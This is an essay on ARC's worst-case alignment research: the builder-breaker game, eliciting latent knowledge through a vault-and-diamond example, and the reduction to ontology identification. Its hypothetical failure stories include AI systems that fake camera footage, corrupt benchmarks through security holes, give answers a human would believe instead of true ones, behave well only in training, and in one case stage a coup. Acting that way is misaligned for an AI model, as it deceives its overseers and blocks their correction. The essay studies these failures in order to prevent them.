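# Problem reduction as partial success in worst-case alignment research

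## Worst-case alignment research and what it means to reduce a problem

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people running them want. Most researchers in the field work with existing models, training one, looking for bad behaviour, then changing the training and looking again. Worst-case alignment research is instead the search for training methods that avoid severe misalignment whatever the model learns internally. It is done mainly at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Nobody has found such a method, but researchers have often replaced a hard problem with a narrower one and argued that solving the narrower one would solve all or most of the harder one. People in the field disagree about whether these replacements are progress, and the answer depends on the details of each case.

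### Why aim at the worst case

Christiano set out the approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most proposed remedies depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, such as what they learn, how they behave in situations unlike their training, and how all this changes as they grow. Christiano would prefer a method that works however those facts turn out.

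Christiano thinks such a high bar may make some of the work easier. Thinking up one story in which a method fails takes much less time than finding out how the method behaves in practice, so a researcher can discard ideas quickly. The stories can use simple, extreme toy cases, since the method has to work in those too. Researchers also don't need to forecast what future AI will look like if the method already works across a very wide range of possibilities.

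Another worry, raised by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is that a method good enough for human-level AI could break soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to devise another. A method that relies on people seeing through the AI's tricks would be an obvious example. Christiano still holds a version of this view in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If that happens, he expects developers to have months or years, rather than decades, to find something else.

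People assume the worst for different reasons, and those reasons support different conclusions. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several of them. If a misaligned AI is looking for a gap in its overseers' checks, a rare gap is as dangerous as a common one, because the AI will search for it. Gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, isn't searching for ways to harm anyone, so the danger in training depends on how common bad outcomes are among those it could reach. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to assume the worst mostly for generality, as cryptographers do when they assume that somebody reads every message. A solution to the pessimistic case also works in milder ones, but not the reverse. ARC can therefore rule out a method with a story in which training could produce a deceptive model, but the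 story doesn't show how often training would produce one. ARC also acknowledges on its website that its approach may completely miss methods that exploit some helpful structure in realistic models.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. He based this on what he called a "soup of optimistic intuitions." One is that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end either in a solution or in a clear picture of why there isn't one. Another is that egregious misalignment seems to him an avoidable mistake, just as opening a compressed file should never let a stranger record your keystrokes, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. In the comments, one reader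 compared the problem to building bridges, which hardly ever collapse on completion even though most possible designs would. Another replied that this comparison assumes someone can sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody can do the equivalent for alignment.

The reply has some force. Christiano himself thinks it would be crazy to be confident based on such intuitions, though he finds them sufficient for a 50% estimate, and he lists feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method. His 2026 estimate is lower, about 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals. But it covers only one programme, which would have to succeed before AI makes the researchers' own work obsolete, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

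A method also has to be competitive, which means it needs little more computation than training the same system without the safety method. Without this condition, a developer could meet the standard simply by declining to build any AI whose plans people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the danger, but they expect that if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them anyway. Ideally, the extra computation for safety would grow more slowly than the computation needed for the system itself. Only experiments can settle how much extra is needed in practice, and Christiano notes that it matters a great deal whether the aligned version needs 1.01 times as much computation or 101 times as much.

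### One round of the builder and breaker game

The day-to-day work is a game with two roles, which one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a method and the breaker describes a case in which it fails. Christiano and colleagues play it on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts that humans cannot check. In their example an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the model, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. But a thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera, and then the forecast video would look fine. So the developers add another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. A round goes like this:

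1. The builder proposes a training strategy. People label the cases they are sure about, the developers train the reporter on those labels, and they hope it goes on answering honestly in cases that people can't judge.
2. The breaker proposes a test case. Suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net (a web of variables with probabilities linking them) and humans reason with a different one. The predictor's variables might record what sits at each point in space, while the human's include "the diamond is in the vault".
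3. The builder describes the reporter that ought to come out of training in that case. This is the direct translator, which reads the predictor's variables and converts them into human terms.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that could come out instead. This is the human simulator, which takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer.
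5. The builder may attack the breaker's scenario as implausible, ask for more detail and look for a contradiction.

The breaker wins here because nothing in the training strategy favours the direct translator, and it isn't obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent would find. Both give the same answers on every training example, because in those examples people believe the truth. Their answers differ only when a theft fools the viewer, which is exactly when the developers need the answer. Play returns to step 1, and the builder needs a new strategy. If the builder had won, the breaker would have tried another test case.

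The breaker has a lot of freedom in choosing counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues admit that no real network is likely to reason purely by Bayes net, but they argue that a worst-case method has to handle the case because it is neither contradictory nor physically impossible. However, a counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has latent knowledge of the correct one.

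Step 5 can also have an effect, at least briefly. In *My research methodology*, Christiano recounts a failure story about an AI that predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself in that much detail. But a model that is merely lower-level than human thinking, or alien to it, raises the same difficulty, so the story came back in amended form.

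### When the game is over

The method can end in two ways. The better outcome is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story. This falls well short of a proof of safety. Christiano expects, at best, convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the algorithm, followed by the much larger job of making it work in practice. The other outcome, which Christiano also counts as a victory, is a general hard case. If every algorithm looks doomed, researchers try to unify the failure stories into one account of why alignment could be impossible, or of what extra assumption about the world would make it possible.

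After a reduction, every known method still has a failure story, and nobody has shown that the remaining problem is hopeless. Narrowing the problem earns no credit in the game, so anyone who presents a reduction as partial success needs a separate argument for it.

### Three things that go by the name of reduction

A reduction is an argument that solving one problem, B, would solve all or most of another problem, A. The remainder is the part of A that would still be unsolved. People use the word "reduction" to mean at least three different things.

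Sometimes there is a proof that solving problem B solves problem A. For example, two words are anagrams if their letters match when put in alphabetical order, so anyone who can sort letters can detect anagrams. But such a proof doesn't show that B is easier than A, since paying the rent reduces to predicting next week's lottery numbers, which is harder.

A restriction picks out a special case of A. Suppose a family moving into a fourth-floor flat has to get all its furniture up the stairs, and starts by working out how to move the piano. The family still has to move the sofa, but if only the piano was in doubt, it can stop worrying. It would have learned almost nothing by starting with a lamp. The value of a restriction therefore depends on a judgement about where the difficulty lies, and usually no proof backs that judgement.

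Researchers can also split A into parts, but solutions to the parts may not combine into a solution to A. For example, a traveller might split a journey into a flight and a train, book both, and then notice that the plane lands ten minutes after the last train leaves. Christiano and colleagues worry about this in ELK. They tentatively see two key difficulties in it, and they are fairly sceptical of research that assumes a solution to one in order to work on the other, because they think such research is likely to miss something important.

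These are easy to confuse because people describe all of them by saying that A "comes down to" B. ARC's best-known reduction is from ELK to ontology identification, the problem of matching the AI's model of the world to the human one. Christiano and colleagues define ontology identification as a special case of ELK and, a page later, treat it as one of ELK's two key difficulties, so it is both a restriction of ELK and one part of a split. They do not prove that solving it would solve ELK.

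### Progress or redescription

On the optimistic view, a good reduction helps researchers even if B remains unsolved, because B is more definite and they find out sooner when an idea fails. Christiano recounts a series of such steps in his own thinking in the decade before 2021, each of which made alignment look less hopeless to him: first a way to state the goal formally, later the idea that people with AI assistants could judge things they can't judge alone, and then a candidate for the cases where that idea fails. A more precise question also makes researchers less likely to declare success mistakenly. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano remarks that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest neural networks, and that this is obvious because ARC has a fairly precise sense of what "explain" means.

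Sceptics argue that many of these steps only restate a problem in new words, without making it easier to solve. A is reduced to B and B to C, and each step looks sensible, but C still contains all of the original difficulty. A commenter on the same post complained that alignment researchers often move the hard part into an abstraction, such as a reward function or a catastrophe detector, and then do rigorous work with the abstraction in place. The work is rigorous, but it may not address what made the problem hard. Some sceptics have done this research themselves. David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC for a little more than a year, and his *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) sets out the central challenges in ARC's research and his reasons for becoming sceptical of it.

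The anagrams and the lottery are both reductions, so neither view can be right about every reduction. Four questions help distinguish such cases. The first is whether solving the narrower problem would solve the broader one. The link may be a proof, an argument with gaps, or little more than a hope, and it is worth finding out which before asking the other questions. The second is whether the narrower problem is more precise or easier to attack. A problem can be precise without being easy to attack, as with predicting next week's lottery numbers.

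Often nobody knows how much of a problem remains after it has been reduced. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Solving it would have been a breakthrough if the figure was 50%, but would have left most of the work to do if it was 5%.

A reduction can also be judged by what came of it. If B was easier, the people who worked on it should have produced something after a few years, whether a solution, an impossibility proof, a useful experiment or a failure they learned from. A lack of results counts against a reduction, though less than it would in a field with more researchers. ARC has since moved on to heuristic explanations, which are accounts of why a network behaves as it does that are weaker than proofs. A 2025 review of AI safety research estimates, in its entry on *Heuristic explanations*,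 that between one and ten people work on them full time.

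## From aligning a powerful AI to asking it what it knows

The first large reduction in ARC's research is from alignment as a whole to ELK. Christiano arrived at ELK indirectly, after several years of proposing training methods and looking for a case in which each one fails. In *My research methodology* he goes through three of these methods in order, and their failures get progressively more exotic but also more specific.

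### Three methods and their failures

The simplest method is human feedback. In Christiano's version, an AI observes the world through cameras and controls some motors. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for plans that people would rate highly.

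This breaks down once the predictive model captures more about the world than the raters understand. Some plans may involve gaining influence in ways no rater would notice, then using it to fake the camera footage. Faked footage can look better than anything that could really happen, so the search picks a plan that produces it. Christiano gives the example of an AI designing a computing cluster. It might change configuration files in ways that open security holes nobody understands, or send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, and so corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's quality. He thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, though far from certain.

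Waiting to see how things turn out doesn't fix the problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagines an AI that writes his emails. He could rate each email as he reads it, but an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails will know far more than he does about which ones work. He could instead wait for the reply, or look back after three years and ask whether the friendship had lasted. Waiting would make judging easier, but it would also give the AI more room to manipulate whatever he judges by.

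The raters therefore need help evaluating plans. In iterated amplification, AI assistants provide this help, for example by pointing out consequences that people missed. People can then answer harder questions, their answers are used to train better assistants, and the cycle repeats. Christiano explains in the interview that checking an AI's nth step of reasoning is much easier for a person who can see what the AI had worked out after n − 1 steps. Debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, belongs to the same family of methods.

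Amplification fails when an AI's knowledge doesn't come in steps. Suppose gradient descent tests a huge number of models of physics on a huge number of videos and keeps one that predicts well. This model also covers things off screen, such as what code is running on a computer. The assistants can't repeat the search, because it took far more computation than an AI can do while answering a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous to store in the AI's weights. The developers aren't competitive if they refuse to use the model, but if they use it, the AI may again find a plan in which off-screen computers hack the cameras, and the assistants can't warn anyone.

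Christiano calls this kind of knowledge inaccessible information. People can't check it directly, and training an AI on things they can check doesn't reliably get the AI to report it. For example, a model might predict what Alice will say next by representing what she is thinking, but still give no usable answer when asked what she is thinking.

Imitative generalization is an attempt to get around this. Developers search for knowledge that people could use to make the predictions themselves, instead of accepting any model that predicts well. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) with an example about dog breeds. Labellers who don't know the breeds have a set of labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. They want to label a new set, in which some huskies are on grass. A neural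 network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a photo mean "husky", which works perfectly on the old photos and fails on the new ones.

To avoid this, the developers search for a set of written instructions, z, with the highest value of

log P(z) + log P(labels | photos, z)

Both probabilities are human judgements, which the developers train models to imitate so that they can score many candidates. P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and the other term is how likely they think the known labels are if the instructions are right. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a photo with white at the bottom" fit the old photos equally well, but people find the first description much more plausible, so it scores higher. People then use it to label some of the new photos, and a model learns from those labels.

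Barnes says the scheme is more a research proposal than an algorithm. It isn't clear that anyone could put everything a network knows about protein folding into words that a person could use. The developers could let z be a neural network with notes on what each part does, but they would need to ensure that the notes are true. If someone wrote "husky detector" next to the part that detects snow, the network would do just as well on the old photos.

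Christiano's counterexample is the failure story about an AI that simulates atoms, in which the scoring rule itself goes wrong. Suppose the camera's data is easy to read off from the atoms. Any z that predicts the videos must include the facts about atoms. The developers also want z to include which atoms make up people and whether those people are alive. But the facts about atoms already predict the videos, so this extra information doesn't raise the second term. It lowers P(z), because adding a claim to a theory can't make the theory more probable. The search therefore leaves out the part the developers most wanted. The same happens in the amended story, where the AI's concepts are merely unfamiliar.

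Christiano first worried that an AI might fool the people rating it. After three failures, he worried more narrowly that an AI might have a good model of the world in terms that people don't share, and that nothing in its training might lead it to translate that model into their terms.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues turn this worry into a research problem using the vault and diamond from their game. The vault, which they call the SmartVault, has so many sensors and actuators that its owner can't work out how to operate it, so an AI does. This AI chooses plans in the same way as the one trained on human feedback, so it may pick a plan that ends in a theft the camera doesn't show. The predictor seems to "know" about the theft, since it could hardly forecast what a camera will show after tampering without accounting for the tampering.

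The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it. A sophisticated enough plan might fool all the cameras, and even if it didn't, an owner who needed ever more of them to protect the diamond from its own security system would be in a dangerous situation. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond will still be there, because an owner who learns that it will be gone can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

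*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the general ELK problem for any model trained by gradient descent. Researchers must change the model and its training so that it can also answer questions, with similar computing resources and similar performance on its original task. It must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. The paper doesn't define knowledge formally, and says a formal definition is unlikely before someone solves the problem. Informally, it treats a model as knowing a fact if some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks that fact and improves the model's performance by doing so. For example, if the forecasts are better because a variable inside the predictor tracks the diamond, the predictor knows where the diamond is. Difficult cases remain open to argument, but the paper says that the methods tried so far fail in cases that are fairly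 clear.

ELK leaves out much of what alignment theorists usually study. Researchers working on it don't have to describe human values, make them coherent, or define agency or corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. They can also set aside decision theory, the nature of counterfactuals, the incentives of powerful optimizers and the search for milder kinds of optimization. Christiano and colleagues expect some of these problems to come back, but would rather face them when a particular algorithm requires an answer. In the AXRP interview, Christiano defends this as a general habit, saying he finds it much easier to research optimization when he is stuck on a concrete problem that depends on it than when his reason is that it seems important.

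### From honest answers to a reward

An AI that answers questions about a diamond is still a long way from an aligned AI. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues sketch a plan, using a deliberately silly example. Suppose that the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes, which people rate from 1 to 10. The resulting AI, Cakey, eventually launches a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes as 10s for the rest of time. The developers want Cakey's knowledge and skills without training Cakey, so they try the following:

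1. Use imitative generalization and amplification to find instructions that would let people with AI assistants bake cakes as delicious as Cakey's.
2. Solve ELK, because the best instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". A solution would link the simulation to things people care about, like whether anyone in it is alive.
3. Write a procedure for scoring predicted futures, which people with AI assistants could follow. It would favour futures in which humans are safe, keep their options open and decide later what they want.
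4. Train a reward model on those scores, and use it to train a new AI.

The same plan should work for any other reward that depends on consequences. Christiano and colleagues warn that every step has many potential problems. But after looking at many of the more obvious hard cases, they believe that ELK contains much of the difficulty of the whole plan. If they are right, solving ELK would take researchers most of the way to a reward that an AI could safely maximize.

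### Why simple questions might be enough

To score futures, Christiano and colleagues rely on what they call narrow elicitation. They only want the AI to answer questions that people already understand, in cases where the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was going on. The AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases. Nor do the people scoring futures need to ask it how good each future is, which would be far too ambitious.

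They mostly want to know whether things look normal for the normal reasons. Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". She assumes he learned this at some point and remembers it. If someone has replaced part of his brain with a tiny machine that makes him say "Paris", the AI mustn't report that he learned it in school. It could say that something beyond human understanding had happened. But if Alice asks for a random number and tiny machines make Bob say 7, the AI can attribute it to chance, because Alice had no better explanation for the 7 to begin with.

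Simple answers like these could guide an AI's long-term plans through a chain of delegation. Few people could say which of two futures a thousand years away is better, but they can compare two versions of themselves tomorrow, one of whom has missed a meal. They choose the version they would most trust to make decisions. That version chooses another, and so on, until the delegates have learned enough to judge the distant future. The AI acts on its predictions about what the final delegate would like. These predictions can be rough, since for a long time the AI's job is to keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf and wait for them to decide what they want.

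The proposal assumes that an AI can keep people safe fairly easily while competing with other AIs, and that people don't mind waiting. Small errors could also build up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk without AI, since their everyday choices gradually change who they are.

Christiano and colleagues find subtle manipulation harder to deal with. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advert, chosen so that five years later this person decides to spend their time making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any point, and narrow elicitation doesn't distinguish a clever plan that people can't understand from random noise. They suggest comparing many possible futures that look equally good today but in which the person sees different adverts. In almost all of them the person thinks a world of paperclips is pretty bad, so the AI should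 discount the exception.

They also point out that comparing many atmospheres would make madness look like the correct result if people stay sane only in the air they are used to and slowly go mad in most slightly different atmospheres. They would therefore add a presumption in favour of conditions people are adapted to. The comparison also depends on what would have happened if other agents had acted differently, and they think it fairly plausible that working this out will remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow ELK.

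ELK was supposed to leave out topics such as counterfactuals and manipulation that people can't recognize, but both have come back in the scoring procedure. Restricting ELK to simple questions makes it easier, partly because some of the difficulty moves to another part of the plan.

### How much of alignment would ELK solve?

The argument linking ELK to alignment has large gaps. The developers can't find the instructions without a working version of imitative generalization, which doesn't exist yet. The scoring procedure is a rough proposal, which Christiano and colleagues offer mainly to illustrate why narrow elicitation might suffice.

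A more basic problem with the final training step is that, even if everything else works perfectly, the new AI might behave well in training and catastrophically once deployed, because it pursues the reward only while that serves some other goal. The plan targets outer alignment (finding a good reward) and leaves much of inner alignment (getting an AI that really pursues it) unsolved. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect the techniques that solve ELK to help here too. Both problems require developers to favour an honest model over a dishonest one that does equally well in training. They also suggest using imitative generalization to learn what an agent knows, so that nobody needs to deploy the agent itself.

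This is plausible, but it is only an analogy. For example, a technique might favour honest answers because they take less computation than dishonest ones, but a trustworthy agent might not take less computation than a treacherous one.

In the AXRP interview, Christiano says he is really scared of sub-problems that assume some part of the algorithm will work well, because researchers often end up pushing most of the difficulty into that part. He prefers assumptions about the outside world, such as that no single decision can cause a catastrophe. ELK does well by this standard, since a solution has to work for whatever predictor gradient descent produces. The claim that ELK is most of the problem does worse, because it depends on several unfinished parts of the algorithm turning out to be manageable.

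Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution. He had earlier estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works. If any such strategy has to solve ELK, the two estimates together imply at least a 50% chance of solving the rest of the problem once ELK is solved. This is only a rough indication of how large he thought the remainder was, because he didn't combine the estimates himself, and the first is about whether a solution exists while the second is about finding a strategy.

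Another argument for working on ELK doesn't depend on the cake plan. According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment seem to believe either that ELK will turn out to be easy in practice or that people can manage with weaker AIs whose work they can follow, until those AIs help them find something better. Nobody the group has spoken to expects to accept a world in which AIs are building a factory in Tanzania and humans can't find out whether it makes killer nanodrones. This is a good reason to think that people must either solve ELK or find a way to avoid it, but it doesn't show that solving ELK would be nearly enough.

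### An old objection in new words?

In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned how much of this was new. He recalled that several people, probably including Christiano, had raised hard cases for iterated amplification early on. One, which he dated to about 2016, was translating between two languages when each person involved knows only one of them. Another was reproducing brilliant flashes of insight. Shah thought "inaccessible information" mostly stated the same sort of objection more clearly and generally, and he asked what had changed to make Christiano start working on a different algorithm.

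Christiano didn't dispute the history. He remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop, he thought in 2016, and said he could probably always have told a story about how amplification might fail. But back then he thought the learning might take place inside the amplification process, which one can picture as an enormous tree of people and assistants consulting one another. He then began to think that amplification could at best supply an "enlightened prior", a well-informed set of starting beliefs to be updated on the evidence. Until mid-2017 he found it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions.

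He attributed the delay partly to his move to applied work in 2016, which he accepts people could criticize. He also hadn't understood what an overseer would need to know for an AI to be safe in the worst case. This seemed very obvious to him by 2021, but only after he had worked through many examples.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why Christiano had written, a month before publishing the idea behind imitative generalization, that his essay on inaccessible information didn't reflect any new pessimism. Christiano answered that the essay dealt with the same kinds of hard cases as one he had written a year and a half earlier, and was meant more to clarify his views than to announce a change in them.

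The restatement came about two years after Christiano had changed his mind, but it added an explanation. The translation example shows a task that amplification seems bad at, but doesn't rule out that learning inside the tree would fix this. According to the later argument, it probably wouldn't, because the intermediate results that the tree needs, such as summary statistics from each half of a dataset, are too large for the model to memorize and take too much computation to reproduce. However, Christiano told Shah that it still wasn't super obvious that the approach can't work, and that he didn't think anyone had written up very clean arguments against it.

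Shah was therefore mostly right about inaccessible information, which made an old problem clearer but not much easier. ELK is a bigger step because it gives researchers a definite test for a proposed training method, which is whether it favours the direct translator over the human simulator. In *ARC's first technical report*, the 2021 post announcing ELK, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) modestly described its main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult and important. It also singled out one core difficulty within ELK, which is essentially ontology identification.

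## From eliciting knowledge to matching two models of the world

A solution to ELK has to work for whatever predictor gradient descent produces, and nobody can list all the possibilities. Christiano and colleagues therefore start with one simple kind of predictor and look for a training method that works at least for that. They try better and better training data, but each attempt fails for much the same reason. These failures lead them from ELK to ontology identification.

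### Two models and two reporters

In the simple case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. Each node stands for something that could vary, such as the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. Together, the tables determine the probability of every complete state of the world. It is easy to generate a random state by starting at the top and following the arrows. Inference, or working back from observations to their likely causes, can be extremely hard because it involves searching for a good explanation.

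Call the first part of the video v₁, the vault's actions a, the rest of the video v₂, and all the predictor's other nodes s. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes v₁ and a and computes

P_predictor(s, v₂ | v₁, a)

Any tampering that it expects must appear somewhere in s.

People also reason with a Bayes net in this case, but theirs has different nodes, h. When they label a training example they have seen the whole video, so they infer

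P_human(h | v₁, a, v₂)

and answer the question from whichever of their nodes are relevant.

The direct translator applies a function to the predictor's nodes, h = f(s). If the predictor has a node for what is at each point in space, the translator can search the points for the diamond and set the human node to "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The human simulator does not use s. It repeats the human's inference from the actions and the video, including the predicted part.

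Suppose the predictor gives a 95% chance that some plan ends with a thief putting a screen in front of the camera and leaving with the diamond. The screen shows a diamond, so the video looks the same as if the diamond were still there. The direct translator puts the chance that the diamond is in the vault at 5%. The human simulator predicts what someone would believe after watching the video, and if people don't know that such a screen is possible, it might answer 99%.

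Nobody can say in general what f should be. Christiano and colleagues picture it as two steps, from the predictor's net to reality and then from reality to the human net, but they admit they can't make this precise. They therefore give an example in which the right translation is clear. It uses John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each time step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive.

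In the example, the grid is the whole world. People see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain changes in these counts with a list of familiar objects. One of these objects, D, has size 5 and drifts diagonally. The predictor has learned the real rules and assigns a probability to each possible history of the cells. To find the probability that a D is in a certain place at a certain time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the pattern of cells that makes up a D appears there at that time. The human simulator calculates the counts from each history, then works out what a person would infer from them. If an unfamiliar pattern produced the same counts as a D, the human simulator would report a D and the direct translator wouldn't.

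### Why the two score the same

People produce the training labels by inference in their own net, and the human simulator repeats that inference, so it reproduces their mistakes. If even one label is wrong, the simulator outscores the direct translator, because the translator's correct answer doesn't match the label.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they see several ways to handle them. Developers could penalize only the answers that people are confident are wrong. AI critics could point out how a label might be mistaken, and people could recheck the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter. An error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is also tolerable if 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator.

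But even perfect labels only produce a tie, as in the first round of the game, because both reporters match every label. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about language models.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator despite the tie, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on and the reporter only needs to put this into human terms. This might be good enough in practice, but in the worst case training could produce the human simulator instead, so the builder needs a way to break the tie.

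### Four ways to get better labels

One way to break the tie would be to find examples where the two reporters disagree but someone knows the right answer. Christiano and colleagues consider increasingly ambitious ways of getting such examples, ignoring any other problems those methods might have.

They start with the easy cases from the first round of the game, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does. The human simulator gets all of these right.

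To get harder cases, a person could operate the vault, try to fool human observers, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator labels this example as tampering, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong and the direct translator gets it right.

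The breaker replies with a better simulator. The observer would have understood the operator's plan if someone had explained it, so a reporter could simulate a person who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to do inference as well as the predictor does. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will look normal, it has presumably identified the vulnerability, and the reporter can identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. The two reporters again perform equally well on every training example. Their answers differ only when the vault's AI exploits something missing from the human net, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

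People could try to learn about transistors. They already improve their nets by reading, arguing and experimenting, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI assistants could speed this up. Amplification and debate are meant to keep the assistants from misleading people. The researchers assume such methods work, because Christiano thinks the most severe difficulties arise even then. With this help, an operator could stage tampering that no unaided person would understand, and a reporter that reasons with the old human net would answer questions about it incorrectly.

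This time the counterexample depends on how much computation training takes. Gradient descent keeps whatever predicts well, while science changes people's beliefs in steps that they understand, and there is no reason to expect both to be equally efficient for every kind of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds the way it does. They find it very plausible that the second model would take much more computation to train. But a competitive method can't use much more computation than the original system, so human understanding may fall short of the predictor's. The bad reporter then reasons with the best net that people can reach within that limit, and it misses any tampering that exploits something the net doesn't capture.

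This counterexample is less secure than the others. Christiano and colleagues say only that it looks plausible on the surface, and they accept that a builder might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. But they don't see how the builder would do it, or how to prove a breaker wrong who simply answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could have learned some feature of the world. The rules of the game don't seem to help much with this kind of dispute.

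If gradient descent is better than science at finding good nets, people could use it to improve their own. Imitative generalization does this by searching for the change to the human net that lets people make the best predictions. Ideally, the change would add a good model of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the best net has no nodes for diamonds or robbers. It might instead keep the old nodes but change what they stand for, which is just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. People who adopted such a net would predict the video very well but couldn't say whether the diamond was in the vault, so they could label only the video.

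Until this last strategy, the bad reporter is always a human simulator, and the human it simulates is better informed each time. Each improvement makes that human harder to fool, which is worth something. If they had to handle a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would push debate, amplification and similar methods as far as they could. But better labels don't favour the direct translator, because whoever produces them still reasons with some human net that a reporter could simulate.

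### "Back to square one"

Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People may be unable to discover the predictor's net by doing science, but once gradient descent has found it, they can look inside. They would be in a similar position if aliens who were simulating our universe gave us their code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the output into a video of us walking around and talking. Working out the rules of the simulation from scratch might take us tens of thousands of years, but with the code, we might need only a few years to find out which parts of it correspond to familiar things. The correct answer might be obvious once somebody found it.

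They aren't satisfied with saying that the correct translation "might be obvious", and want to describe how people would recognize it for any net that the breaker proposes. The procedure could be far too slow to use in practice, as long as a team of people with AI assistants could follow it given enough time. Without such a procedure, they write, they are "back to square one", where people have a net that predicts very well and want to use it to answer questions about diamonds. These people believe a correct reporter exists and can label some examples to help find it, but an ordinary search might find a human simulator instead.

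The researchers have still learned something. At the start, a builder could hope that cleverer labelling would be enough. It now looks as if developers have to favour the direct translator because of how it works, since they can't identify it from its answers in training. One way to try this is to use a regularizer, an extra penalty during training on features such as a reporter's complexity.

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the AI does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main challenge is finding the correspondence. They use "inference" very broadly, to include deduction from logical premises. An ontology here is the set of things that a model of the world refers to.

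The predictor may be able to translate easily. It might predict well how people use the word "diamond", just as a physicist can switch between talking about quantum fields and talking about tables. But training doesn't push the reporter to translate.

The easiest mismatch to imagine is between a person who thinks about solid objects and an AI that thinks about atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this useful for examples but doubt it will happen. If it did, it might be one of the easier cases, since science has a good chance of keeping up with gradient descent there. Another possibility is an AI that predicts long-term events using alien principles of sociology that don't involve what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's thinking aren't what a person would recognize as concepts at all. They note that language models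 contain some structures that people recognize and many that people don't.

### What the special case leaves out

Ontology identification is a special case of ELK, so any method that solves ELK in the worst case must also solve ontology identification. But a method that solves ontology identification might fail on every other kind of predictor. Failures in the special case are therefore more informative than successes. A method that fails when the predictor is a tidy Bayes net doesn't solve worst-case ELK. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be weird for a reporter to fail on this predictor but work on realistic ones, which they expect to make the problem harder, if anything.

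They tentatively identify the remainder as learned optimization, in which the predictor does some learning or planning of its own. Suppose the predictor trains a small model partway through a forecast to simulate the objects in the vault more quickly. The small model may know things that the rest of the predictor doesn't, so the reporter needs an inner reporter to translate them. A good reporter would apply the solution to ELK to the small model. A bad one would use plain gradient descent to find an inner reporter that answers as a person would. Both could do equally well in training, so the same tie recurs at the level of the inner reporter.

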